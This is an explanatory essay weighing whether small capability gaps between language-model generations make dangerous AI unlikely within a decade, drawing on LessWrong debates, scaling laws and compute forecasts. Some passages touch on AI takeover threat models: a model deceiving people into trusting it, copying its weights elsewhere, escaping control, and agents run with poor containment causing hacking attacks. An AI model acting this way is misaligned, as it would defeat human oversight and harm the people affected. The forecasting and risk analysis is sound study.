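# Whether the capability gap between successive language-model generations implies that dangerous AI is unlikely within the next decade

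## The 2023 argument and the terms it uses

Large language models are programs that produce text. Companies release them in generations, major versions that usually carry a number, such as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 (2022), GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5.5 (2026). Later generations have generally done better on tests of knowledge, reasoning and programming. Many researchers fear that a future generation will be able to cause a catastrophe, or help people cause one, but they disagree about how soon. One sceptical argument is based on the capability gap, the difference in measured ability between two generations. If these gaps are modest and stay modest, the next decade may bring too few generations to get from present models to a dangerous one.

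### The exchange on LessWrong

In July 2023, Rudi C gave a six-sentence version of this answer on LessWrong, a forum where many people who work on AI risk post. The comment (collected in *All of Rudi C's Comments + Replies*) responded to *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, a set of very short stories in which well-meant rules backfire. In one story, a manager orders a safety researcher to stop investigating a new model's unexplored capabilities and work only on its trouble with tattooed and pierced faces, because the regulator will not approve the model until the company fixes that. Rudi C objected that existential risk from AI (the risk of human extinction or something comparably final) was "speculative and relatively far off", whereas companies exploiting regulation for profit were a present evil.

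Daniel Kokotajlo, who then worked at OpenAI and has since become a prominent AI forecaster, answered that the risk was "something like 4 years away". When another reader asked where the number came from, Kokotajlo called it a personal opinion. Kokotajlo thought the field had already made the difficult innovations and that most of what remained was scaling, which means building the same kind of system with more computing power and data. Kokotajlo had also asked people with longer timelines which skills an AI would need both to speed up AI research and to take over, but would still lack in ten years, and had found none of their answers satisfying.

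The reader who asked had noticed the same four-year figure in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (5 July 2023), but there it was a research deadline, not a forecast of danger like Kokotajlo's. OpenAI wrote that superintelligence, AI much smarter than humans, "could arrive this decade", and gave itself four years to work out how to control such a system.

Rudi C's reply can be set out as five premises:

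1. The prior is that dangerous AI will not happen this decade, and years of reading arguments to the contrary have not overturned it.
2. GPT-4 is arguably an artificial general intelligence (AGI) already, but it is weak, slow and expensive, and has little agency, meaning little ability to pursue a goal through many steps on its own.
3. GPT-4 has already used up the high-quality data, along with tricks such as ensembling, which means combining the outputs of several models.
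4. Four years on, GPT-5.5 will be ahead of GPT-4 by about as much as GPT-4 was ahead of GPT-3.5.
5. Nobody will solve the context-window problem in those four years, or even this decade.

A prior is the probability a person gives to a claim before considering the evidence at hand. Rudi C also used the statistical term "null hypothesis" for the starting assumption that no dangerous AI will appear unless evidence shows otherwise. The comment gives no reason for starting there. A commenter on *The basic argument for AI safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gave a reason in the case of superintelligence, arguing that it could arrive in any of many decades, so the chance of it arriving in a particular one is very small. In a thread under *Upcoming AI regulations are likely to make for an unsafer world*, however, Rudi C called medium-term existential risk from AI "very difficult to bound"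 in any direction, which is hard to reconcile with a firm prior against it.

Rudi C's concession that GPT-4 might already be an AGI was not unusual in 2023. *AISN #14*, an AI safety newsletter, described AGI as performing well on a wide range of cognitive tasks, which GPT-4 did, and reserved "superintelligence" for systems far beyond people. Brookings' *How close are we to AI that surpasses human intelligence* describes a preprint in which industry researchers said GPT-4 could reasonably be called a first, unfinished form of AGI. It also reports that academics scorned the preprint. The software designer Andy Matuschak called GPT-4 "a weak, slow, amnesiac AGI", which is nearly Rudi C's wording. Rudi C questioned whether the models would become strong and independent enough to matter, not whether they were general.

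### How language models are built and improved

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats the step. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are billions of adjustable numbers. During pretraining, developers feed the model a very large collection of text and repeatedly adjust the parameters to improve its predictions of the next token. In reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards, the model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and training software adjusts the parameters to make responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. In 2023 the scores mostly reflected human preferences about chat answers. Since September 2024 developers have also used reinforcement learning heavily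 on problems with checkable solutions, to produce reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Inference means running the finished model. The parameters no longer change, but generating each token takes computing time.

Rudi C's complaints concern different stages of this process. Slowness and expense arise at inference, while the used-up data limits pretraining. More reinforcement learning, or better software around the model, might strengthen agency even if pretraining stalled. The context window is the number of tokens a model can take in at once. Rudi C's complaint about it was partly about quality, since the reply linked to *Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023), which had found that models often miss information placed midway through a long input.

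The idea that gains follow a predictable course comes from scaling laws. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's prediction error to its size, its data and the computing power spent on training. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a widely used one in 2022:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the average error in predicting the next token of unseen text, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that no model can eliminate, because text is partly unpredictable. A, B, α and β are constants estimated from many training runs. Hoffmann and colleagues put α at about 0.34 and β at about 0.28.

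If a developer makes the model (N) ten times larger and trains it on ten times as much text (D), training uses about a hundred times as much compute, because the number of arithmetic operations grows roughly with N times D. The term with N falls to 46% of its former value and the term with D to 52%, so the error above the floor roughly halves. A second hundredfold increase in compute roughly halves it again, but the absolute improvement is only about half as large as the first. If good text runs out, D stops growing and its term stops shrinking, however large the model becomes.

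L measures error in predicting text. It does not measure how well a model can debug a program or plan an attack on a computer network, and a small fall in L may accompany a large change in such abilities or hardly any. So the fact that each further improvement in L requires far more resources than the last supports the sceptic less than it first appears to. The formula also covers only pretraining, while improvements increasingly come from refinements made after the main training, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an article on that year's international scientific report on AI risks.

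The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, which Rudi C used as the yardstick, is hard to place on a scaling curve because OpenAI did not publish GPT-4's size or training compute. OpenAI did publish test results, reporting that GPT-3.5 scored 70% and GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. In tests by Liu and colleagues, GPT-4 was more accurate than GPT-3.5. The versions they used took in about 8,000 tokens for GPT-4 and 4,000 for the standard GPT-3.5. They ran GPT-4 on only part of their tests because the full set would have cost more than $6,000.

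OpenAI first offered GPT-3.5 models in early 2022, put one into ChatGPT that November, and released GPT-4 in March 2023. The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 therefore took about a year at most. Rudi C expected the next step of that size to take four years, which implied a marked slowdown, on the grounds that data and tricks had run out.

### Two steps left unstated

The five premises do not by themselves yield the conclusion. It follows only if GPT-4's level plus all the gaps that fit into the decade is still below the level at which AI becomes dangerous. Rudi C estimated the size of one gap. The argument also depends on the later gaps being no larger and on the dangerous level being more than a few gaps above GPT-4.

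Version numbers are a poor guide to the size of later gaps, because the company chooses them. Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 amid a shift to rapid-fire AI updates*, reported that GPT-5.5 came six weeks after GPT-5.4. A company that releases a model every six weeks will show small differences between successive models even if its yearly progress is fast. One complaint in the LessWrong discussion *GPT-5.5 The System Card* is that with frequent releases each one feels "only slightly better", so no single release causes alarm. Anyone who claims the gaps are equal therefore has to name the models being compared and the measure used. Rudi C named the models, and GPT-5.5 arrived well within the four years, but "about the gap" could refer to exam scores, usefulness at work or the length of task a model can finish, and these need not improve at the same rate.

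Equal capability gaps between generations are no reassurance if dangerous AI is only a few gaps away. *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a written debate on LessWrong, illustrates this with an informal ladder. It places GPT-1 (2018) at about elementary-school level in writing, GPT-2 (2019) at middle school, GPT-3 (2020) at high school and GPT-4 (2023) at undergraduate level "in all the majors at once", then puts Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 model from Anthropic, at graduate school. Each step is one stage of schooling, yet two or three more steps of the same size from GPT-4 lead past the graduate student to the working expert. The debater who set out the ladder introduced it as a "naive argument", and school stages do fit these models badly. Rudi C remarked in another comment that GPT-4, though superhuman in many ways, could not do date arithmetic correctly. Still, a person can accept the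 whole forecast about GPT-5.5 and reject the conclusion by setting a lower threshold for danger.

Elsewhere Rudi C gave reasons for placing it high. Language models were slow. Even the fast version of GPT-3.5 was only a bit quicker than a person, and running a model in a loop to make it act on its own was slower still. Their parameter files were so large that moving them would leave traces in network logs, so a model could not easily copy itself elsewhere. Rudi C added that many problems are "NP", meaning that proposed solutions are quick to check, and that people could therefore make good use of a weak superintelligence even if it did not share their aims. These are reasons to think that people could keep a model under control, but they are much weaker evidence that a person could not do serious harm with one.

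### What "this decade" and "dangerous" can mean

"This decade" most naturally means the 2020s. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI forms research team to tackle dangers of AI 'superintelligence'* (2023) interpreted OpenAI's use of the phrase as "by the end of the decade", and later sceptics have sometimes given an exact date, as in the title of *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* (2025). The phrase could also mean the ten years after Rudi C's comment, up to July 2033. Anyone who repeats the argument today probably means the next ten years, up to December 2036.

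This choice changes the number of gaps over which the argument must hold. The table divides each period, counted from July 2023, by the time one gap takes. It first uses the four years that Rudi C predicted, and then the two years and nine months that passed before OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) announced the model on 23 April 2026. The last column assumes, for the calculation, that GPT-5.5 brought exactly the forecast gap in capability.

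| "This decade" ends | Gaps at the predicted pace | Gaps at the pace of GPT-5.5's release |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2030 | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| July 2033 | 2.5 | 3.6 |
| December 2036 | 3.3 | 4.8 |

At either pace, someone who thinks danger begins three gaps above GPT-4 would accept the sceptical conclusion for the 2020s but reject it for the period to 2036.

"Dangerous AI" is an even looser term. In the broadest sense it means AI that could cause or enable catastrophic harm, which could happen in three main ways. People might misuse a model, for example to build a biological weapon. AI might automate AI research so fast that nobody can oversee the results. Or a system might escape human control and act against its makers. OpenAI separated some of these risks in 2023. Its new team was to work on superintelligent systems "going rogue", while its existing safety work still covered misuse, economic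 disruption and disinformation.

GPT-4's weaknesses hinder some of these routes more than others. Low agency makes escape difficult, because a system that loses track of its task after a few steps cannot evade anyone for long. It does little to prevent misuse, because the human supplies the goal and the persistence. High running costs would hold back automated research, which gets its speed from many copies working at once, but they might not deter a single well-funded attacker.

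Rudi C reached different conclusions for different senses of "dangerous AI", holding that the decade was probably safe from AI that escapes control but that harm had already begun from obedient AI in the hands of a few powerful companies, the sense closest to misuse. The reply to Kokotajlo denies that dangerous AI is likely this decade, and its reasons all concern what the models themselves can do. In another comment, about AI companies censoring what their models may tell users, Rudi C warned that such practices were already pushing society towards a concentration of wealth through AI, which was an existential risk in its own right, "even if the AI is dumb enough that it is not by itself dangerous".

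## The case that dangerous AI is more than a decade away

Rudi C's short comment gave several reasons for doubt that other sceptics have since argued separately and at length. Some think that each generation now costs far more than the last and adds less, or that language models lack abilities that more training of the same kind will never give them. Others accept that models will keep improving but expect society to adopt them slowly, or expect the need for experiments, clinical trials and factories to delay the use of any ideas the models produce. Most of these writers argue against AGI or superintelligence arriving soon. This is a narrower claim than that no dangerous AI will arrive, because people could do serious harm with a less capable system.

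### Diminishing gains

In August 2025, soon after OpenAI released GPT-5, *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, by the computer scientist Cal Newport, asked whether AI was already about as good as it would be for some time. According to Newport, GPT-3 and GPT-4 improved so much on their predecessors because OpenAI made the models larger and pretrained them on more text. After GPT-4, companies kept doing this, but the improvements shrank. From autumn 2024 they shifted their effort to post-training, which refines a pretrained model for particular kinds of task. Newport compared pretraining to building a car and post-training to tuning it, and said the industry had mostly been tuning since GPT-4. He expected this to give customers better products, but no more leaps like the one to GPT-4.

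Newport cited the reception of GPT-5 as evidence. The model seemed slightly better for some uses and worse for others, and within days more than 4,000 ChatGPT users signed a petition asking OpenAI to bring back an older model, GPT-4o. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, called GPT-5 "overdue, overhyped, and underwhelming". He also told Newport that few companies seemed to find the 2025 models much more useful than those of 2024, despite their better benchmark scores. None of this measures ability very directly, since a petition shows which model people liked, and a company may get little out of a better model simply because it has not changed how its employees work.

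El Louadi (2025) tried to quantify the trend in *Humanity in the Age of AI*. Yearly spending on AI research and development rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. But MMLU scores cannot exceed 100%, and GPT-4 had already reached 86.4% in 2023, so no later model could have improved on it by 16 points. The falling gains are therefore better evidence about the test than about the models.

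The version of this argument closest to Rudi C's appeared in April 2025, in a list of reasons for doubt on the Effective Altruism Forum. The list described two steps as moderate, the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and the one from GPT-4 to o3-mini, a small reasoning model. One reader replied that a small step can matter more than a large one. A child changes more between infancy and toddlerhood than a student does between college and a doctorate, but the student ends up able to do research.

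Newport's argument depends on the gains from post-training staying narrow and slow, so faster progress after 2024 would count heavily against it. Progress did speed up in software. The philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, cites measurements by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. METR tracks the length of software tasks that leading models complete half the time, measured by how many hours a skilled person would need. That length has doubled about every seven months since 2019, but every three to four months since 2024, the period in which Newport saw progress falter. A defender of Newport could reply that programming is where one would expect post-training to work, since a computer can check the answers.

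### Missing abilities

According to a long forecast posted on LessWrong in early 2025, gains might stay confined to such tasks because language models apply templates learned in training and fail when a task departs from them or needs a long chain of connected steps. On this view, reinforcement learning would make the models reliable for a fixed set of tasks with checkable answers, but little of the skill would carry over to other tasks. Developers could train a model to reason for longer, but each extension would require far more resources than the last because the model never learns a general ability to keep its reasoning on track.

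The author's main evidence was how much help the models needed. In early 2023 enthusiasts built AutoGPT, a simple program that ran GPT-4 in a loop to pursue a goal. The author argued that if language models had any real autonomy, even this crude set-up would have brought it out. This is good evidence about GPT-4 but weaker evidence about later models, since developers may be able to train in abilities that earlier models lacked.

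Readers also objected that a model reliable only in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, might still help people find whatever is missing, because those fields make up much of the work of AI research. They added that small improvements add up. In one public contest, programmers combined 21 changes to cut the time needed to train a small language model by a factor of 15. The author replied that technology advances by distinct discoveries, and that the aeroplane did not come from refining carriages.

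The author was sceptical about language models but thought that AI was missing only a few new ideas. The author guessed that these would take five to fifteen years, and expected that by default everyone would die within a year of the breakthrough. Counted from early 2025, that range runs from 2030 to 2040. This supports the claim that the 2020s are safe, but only partly supports the claim that the years up to December 2036 are.

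An October 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum gave a far more confident forecast, putting the chance of AGI within seven years at well under 0.1%. It defined AGI as a system that thinks, plans and learns as people do, and that can learn from as few examples as a person needs, or fewer. A person may grasp a new idea from one or two examples, while a language model typically needs a great many. The post argued that because real work often involves new situations, only a system that learns this efficiently could automate all human labour or outwit humanity and take over.

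The author drew on several kinds of evidence:

- Benchmarks favour questions that software can grade, and most intellectual work is not like that.
- METR had found that programmers were 19% less productive when they used an AI assistant.
- Developers have no collection of recorded computer use to match the books and web pages that taught models to write.
- About three quarters of AI experts doubted that scaling up language models would lead to AGI.

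The survey result is weaker evidence than it first appears, because developers have not relied on scaling alone. An expert who doubts that larger models would be enough may still expect larger models plus new training methods to be enough. The productivity figure is also out of date. Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist and a sceptic of a different kind, wrote in September 2026 that AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies and that teams ship software moderately faster as a result, though it remains unclear whether users are better off.

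Several readers thought that the definition set the bar too high. They argued that a system that works a hundred times faster than a person, at a thousandth of the cost, does not need to learn efficiently, just as an aeroplane does not need to flap its wings. The author replied that driverless cars still depended on restricted areas and remote staff after years of investment. The two sides disagree about whether enormous amounts of data and practice can substitute for quick learning. This question matters less for dangerous AI, since a model could help someone break into a power company's network without being able to do every human job.

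The author also held that a new kind of AI could not go from first idea to AGI in seven years. One reader pointed out that hardly anyone took language models seriously in 2018, and that seven years later they were solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems. The author replied that even if the optimists were right, language models would have needed nine to fourteen years to get from the first papers to AGI. That may be a fair correction, but it is not enough to support the longer forecast, because a new approach that began today and took nine years would reach AGI in 2035.

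The author predicted that language models would fail tests such as making a new scientific or theoretical discovery, playing a newly released video game, and picking stocks that beat the market. In the comments, the author added that a model would deserve credit for a novel idea if it could read the mathematical literature and produce new proofs. The author also cited ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that people find easy but on which the best systems then scored under 30%.

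Models have since passed most of these tests. Williams lists two results from 2026, a computer-checked AI proof that settled one of the Millennium Prize problems and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis by an Anthropic mathematician working with the company's model Claude. The LessWrong author had said in advance that all bets were off if AI solved mathematics. Mathematics is not solved, but these are among its most famous problems. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). With a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models, it also scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small, unfamiliar interactive games. It is less clear whether AI can beat the stock market. Astral Codex Ten's *the ai superforecasters are here* mentions a builder of AI forecasting systems who reported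 beating the market by 25%, but this could be luck.

The remaining argument concerns work that nobody can check mechanically. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones (*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*). They had AI agents carry out research and write it up, and expert reviewers rejected the papers. They plan to repeat the exercise with newer models. If reviewers start to accept the papers, the argument that AI lacks an ability needed for open-ended work will lose its best current evidence.

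### Slow adoption

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that even if models keep improving, AI will take decades to transform the world, as electricity and the internet did. They divide the process into stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns those methods into products. People and organisations then have to adopt the products and reorganise their work around them. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, gives the example of a new language model (an invention), a legal research tool built on it (an innovation) and the slow process of persuading law firms to use the tool. Each stage has its own speed limit, so a sudden advance in the laboratory does not produce an equally sudden change outside it.

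People who hold this view often cite radiology. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would soon outperform them. The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital, now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, yet according to Prospect it employs 55% more radiologists than when Hinton spoke.

GPT-5's poor reception sent new readers to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, and the two were annoyed that the release had won them converts. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they wrote that anyone persuaded by the release had perhaps not understood their thesis, because one product update should not change a person's view of AI's whole course (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025). By the same reasoning, an impressive release would not refute the thesis.

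Better evidence against them would be rapid change in the economy, or AI that plainly surpassed people in fields where they expected people to be near the limit. One such field was forecasting, where they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people on events such as elections. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best systems had probably matched superforecasters, people with exceptionally accurate records. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the systems might simply be copying betting markets, since the forecasts of one earlier model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. Even parity would fall short of outperforming people, so the prediction holds for now, but only narrowly.

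In *AI is not a normal technology*, the pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026) argues that the whole dispute depends on whether AI will eventually do everything a person can. If it will, the comparison with electricity fails, because AI could manage its own adoption and electricity could not. theahura thinks no task is out of reach in principle, since a company can pay people to record themselves doing it and add the recordings to the next training run. Sceptics could once take "AI cannot do this" as the null hypothesis, but theahura believes they no longer can.

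Narayanan replies that AI can take over any work that people understand well enough to specify as a task, but the work between tasks, which is hard to write down, stays with people. Even if AI could do every specified task in most office jobs, Narayanan expects no sudden change, because people would still set the pace. The disagreement is therefore about whether the work between tasks can also be recorded and learned. Nobody has settled this, but programmers' experience so far fits Narayanan's account fairly well.

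However, slow adoption is a reason to expect safety from only some dangers. The argument makes sense for mass unemployment, which requires millions of employers to change what they do. But law firms' reluctance to buy new software offers no protection against a single terrorist who wants help with a weapon. The companies that build AI can also use a new model in their own research the day it is ready. Narayanan acknowledged in a 2026 conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, that AI researchers had needed to adapt before people in most other professions.

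### Limits outside software

Better thinking cannot speed up some kinds of work, and drug development is the usual example. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has suggested that AI might shorten it from years to months. The blog policyskeptic (2025) relays a rebuttal by Derek Lowe, a columnist who works in the industry. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts protein structures, but a lack of structures was never what made drug development slow. Researchers must work out which protein matters, make a compound that affects it, and test that compound in animals and people, and having a correct structure does not shorten those trials.

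The economist Tyler Cowen makes a broader version of the case in a talk summarised in New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026). He expects AI to raise economic growth only from about 2% a year to about 2.5%, because of human bottlenecks. He also expects two large new categories of job, running experiments for AI and gathering data for it, which makes sense only if AI remains short of facts that people have to collect.

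Some of these limits can change. Clinical trials take years partly because of regulation, and Kapoor and colleagues would start by questioning that regulation, for example by asking whether computer simulation could replace some of the testing. A drug that reached patients safely in a fraction of the usual time would be strong evidence against the limit. So would reliable simulations of living tissue, or robots that ran laboratories without staff.

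The argument is weaker for danger than for medicine. Drug trials take so long because they have to show that a drug is safe and effective, and someone trying to cause harm can skip that step. Making a biological weapon would still require materials, equipment and practical skill, which are real obstacles, but a cyberattack needs hardly any of them. Williams notes that in 2026, without any laboratory work, AI systems found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in widely used software.

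### What sceptics hold in late 2026

Since 2025, Newport has stopped suggesting that language models are about as good as they will get. But in September 2026, after Anthropic employees had said publicly that the AI they were building might kill billions of people, Newport replied in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that nobody knows how to build superintelligence or whether it is possible. If it is possible, Newport argues, it is "many, many key technical innovations" away, and scaling up language models will not reach it. Newport dismisses the hope that models will find those innovations themselves, and the futurist Ramez Naam (2026), in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, is also sceptical that AI research will accelerate itself. Newport expects more "cyber mayhem" in the near future rather than a catastrophe, and now wants outside intervention.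 Newport cites hacking attacks that summer on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and says OpenAI caused them by removing restrictions from a large number of agents and running them with poor containment.

Williams sets out the most careful of the later sceptical arguments against three predictions: that AI will automate most AI research within a few years, that this will quickly produce systems far beyond human ability, and that those systems will transform the world soon afterwards. The sceptics Williams calls responsible accept that progress is rapid and do not predict that it is about to stop. But they expect self-improvement to be slower, superintelligence to be patchier and weaker, and social change to be more gradual.

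Williams shares many of these doubts, partly because enormous, sudden changes are rare and claims about them need strong evidence. But Williams finds none of the sceptical arguments decisive, and admits that the record of past forecasts favours the other side. Superforecasters in a 2022 tournament gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did so in July 2025. Williams's position also has little bearing on the next ten years in particular, because someone who expects a development to take much longer than "a few years" may still expect it before December 2036.

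The four arguments depend on the gap between generations to very different degrees. Newport's original argument requires small gaps, so it fails if a new generation is much better in all areas. The missing-abilities argument would still hold after a large gain in mathematics or programming, but not after one in open-ended work. The arguments from slow adoption and physical limits would hold even if the gap were large in every area, because they concern what happens after a model is built. However, slow adoption and physical limits offer the least protection against harms that need few users and little equipment. Narayanan also says the adoption argument holds "unless and until" something breaks the pattern, such as AI that improves itself. Narayanan thinks people could lose control of that process if they were no longer involved in it at all, and that it would be better to regulate such a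 closed loop than to limit computing power.

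## The case that dangerous AI arrives within a decade

Someone can expect dangerous AI within ten years without expecting the next generation of models to be a great leap. Kokotajlo answered Rudi C's side of the argument in 2023, partly with a point about the skills that AI still lacked and partly with one about computing power. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, added in 2025 that developers have several ways to improve a model, so progress can continue even if one of them stops working. Each of these arguments could hold even if the others failed.

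### The missing-skills exercise

Kokotajlo recommended that people who doubted AGI was close list the skills an AI would need to speed up AI research enormously, and those it would need to have a good chance of disempowering humanity. They would then imagine running OpenAI and wanting to build such a system, and ask which of those skills GPT-4 lacks when a program like AutoGPT runs it in a loop, and how to add them. Kokotajlo found no fundamental obstacle, only a need for more scaling of various kinds.

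The abilities needed for AI research would include writing code, keeping an experiment going for days and judging which experiments are worth running. *How would something like OmegaStar be transformative?* discusses imagined systems trained with vastly more compute. Among the abilities relevant to disempowering humanity, it mentions planning, understanding one's own strategic position and deceiving people into thinking a system is trustworthy. An obstacle to takeover would not necessarily prevent misuse, because a person can do the planning.

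Sceptics have often named a missing skill shortly before a model acquired it. In 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn that an object on a table moves when somebody pushes the table, because no text explains it. According to 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, GPT-3.5 could answer the question fairly consistently within months, and GPT-4 answered it easily. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy said that AI agents would need another decade to work. Two months later, after trying some new ones, he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. These cases are not a fair sample, because people remember predictions that failed badly, but they are a reason to put less trust in sceptics' judgements about what is out of reach.

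The best reply came in July 2023, the same month as the LessWrong exchange. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, TsviBT (2023) argued that an AI does not start improving without limit just because nobody can say what would stop it. Similarly, a bridge stays up because somebody knew how to build it, not merely because nothing prevents it from staying up.

Kokotajlo offered animal breeding as a counterexample, since breeders get results without understanding what happens inside the animals. TsviBT answered that breeders select from stock that evolution has already refined, but AI developers have nothing comparable. The thousands of people working on the problem may well find the missing ideas, but that does not show that anyone has them already.

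The exercise is stronger evidence if a serious obstacle would be easy to see in advance. Suppose a person thinks there is a 50% chance that no serious obstacle exists, and then hears that well-informed sceptics cannot name one. If sceptics would miss a real obstacle 70% of the time, that chance rises only to 59%. If they would miss it just 10% of the time, it rises to 91%. The history of AI suggests that real obstacles are hard to see beforehand, which favours TsviBT, but also that the obstacles people do see are often not real.

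Sceptics have some support too. In 2023, TsviBT identified as an obstacle that a language model's concepts stay fixed after training and that it learns inefficiently, a point later sceptics also stressed. In October 2026, 80,000 Hours still listed both faults among AI's biggest weaknesses, while suggesting that more pretraining and longer context windows might compensate. By the time of *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, TsviBT was arguing only that AGI within ten years was not extremely likely, which is consistent with a 40% chance.

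### How much computing power would be enough

Kokotajlo credited the second line of reasoning to Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Cotra's "Bio Anchors" report treated the arrival date of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did, as depending on three uncertain quantities:

- how much compute it would take to train such a system with the ideas of 2020
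- how quickly the compute available for training grows
- how quickly new ideas reduce the amount needed.

*What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* calls the first of these the most subjective. Cotra expressed it as a probability distribution over many orders of magnitude (factors of ten). The second and third combine into effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. If training compute grows fourfold in a year and better algorithms make it three times as effective, effective compute grows twelvefold, or by about 1.08 orders of magnitude.

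The probability that the threshold has been crossed after t years is then

P(t) = F(g × t)

where g is the yearly growth of effective compute in orders of magnitude, and F(x) is the probability that x orders or fewer are enough. The same formula works for any threshold, including a chosen level of danger.

Suppose dangerous AI requires up to 12 orders of magnitude more effective compute than 2023 levels, and the threshold is equally likely to fall in each order. If effective compute grows by 1.4 orders a year, it will rise by 7 orders in five years, which gives a 58% chance of reaching dangerous AI in that time. At half that rate, it will rise by 3.5 orders, and the chance is 29%. The table also includes the twelvefold annual growth that 80,000 Hours uses, and a more sceptical version that assumes a 40% chance that 12 orders would not be enough.

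| Yearly growth in effective compute | Even spread, 5 years | Even spread, 10 years | 40% reserved, 5 years | 40% reserved, 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 orders (5 times) | 29% | 58% | 18% | 35% |
| 1.08 orders (12 times) | 45% | 90% | 27% | 54% |
| 1.4 orders (25 times) | 58% | 100% | 35% | 60% |

The 100% figure is a reason to doubt the method, because an even spread over 12 orders of magnitude assumes that 12 are certain to be enough, and nobody knows that. The method also gives odd results over time. Suppose effective compute has risen by four orders and no dangerous AI has appeared. Another five years at 1.4 orders a year would cover seven of the remaining eight, so the chance of dangerous AI in those years would be 88%, up from 58% for the first five. If 40% of the probability were reserved for the possibility that 12 orders are not enough, the figure would rise only from 35%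 to 44%. Cotra's framework allows for such a reserve, including the possibility that no amount of compute would be enough with present ideas.

A sceptic can also keep the range of 12 orders of magnitude but put most of the probability near the top. Cotra estimated a 50% chance that 12 orders of magnitude more compute than 2020 levels would be enough. Kokotajlo thought the chance was much higher, because so many research programmes would look promising with a trillion times more compute. In the discussion under *Review of fun with 12 OOMs of compute*, Kokotajlo calculated that raising Cotra's 50% to 80%, without changing the shape of the curve, would put the median arrival date in the late 2030s.

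The reviewers objected that nobody would have 12 more orders of magnitude of compute any time soon. They asked why anyone should be more confident that a project could succeed with a million dollars just because it could succeed with a trillion.

Kokotajlo replied with the example of a bridge. Someone who knows little about bridges might guess that a new one will need anywhere from 100 to a billion tons of steel. If they then learn that the longest bridge in the world took 450,000 tons, they can discard almost all the higher guesses, and every remaining guess becomes more likely, including the low ones. If the original guesses were spread evenly over the orders of magnitude, the chance that the bridge needs less than 1,000 tons rises from 14% to 27%.

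Ruling out some outcomes and scaling up the probabilities of the rest does not always work, as a commenter showed with an example. Two coins are tossed, and the score is 1 if the first lands heads, 2 if the first lands tails and the second heads, and 3 if both land tails. The chances are 50%, 25% and 25%. Learning that the second coin landed heads rules out a score of 3. Scaling up the remaining probabilities to total 100% would give 67% for a score of 1, but the right answer is still 50%, because the second coin has no bearing on the first. Likewise, evidence that enormous amounts of compute would be enough may have no bearing on whether there is a route that needs far less.

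Kokotajlo accepted that AI could have this structure but doubted that it did. Someone who gives an 80% chance that 12 orders of magnitude would be enough, but only a 20% chance that six would, must think the requirement is very likely to fall in the upper half of the range. They must also think it is much more likely to be 11 orders than 13, and Kokotajlo saw no basis for such precision. This is a good argument against a steep curve, but it applies only to people who already accept the 80%. Someone who gives 12 orders a 30% chance can have a fairly smooth curve and still expect little in the next decade.

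The researcher Carl Shulman argued that AI is unusually likely to arrive in a period when its inputs are growing unusually fast. TsviBT replied that this argument is valid only if all the necessary inputs are growing. If AGI also needs original ideas about intelligence, the relevant input is the number of people able to have them, which is growing much more slowly than compute. Such ideas often depend on earlier ones, so adding people may not help much. TsviBT gave AGI a 3–10% chance of arriving in the following 10 to 15 years and guessed a median arrival date of about 2075.

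People who use the framework can also reach very different dates. In *AI Timelines*, a dialogue held later in 2023, Cotra expected AI to be able to do 99% of fully remote jobs in 13 years, and Kokotajlo in four. The third participant, Ege Erdil of the research group Epoch, expected it in 40.

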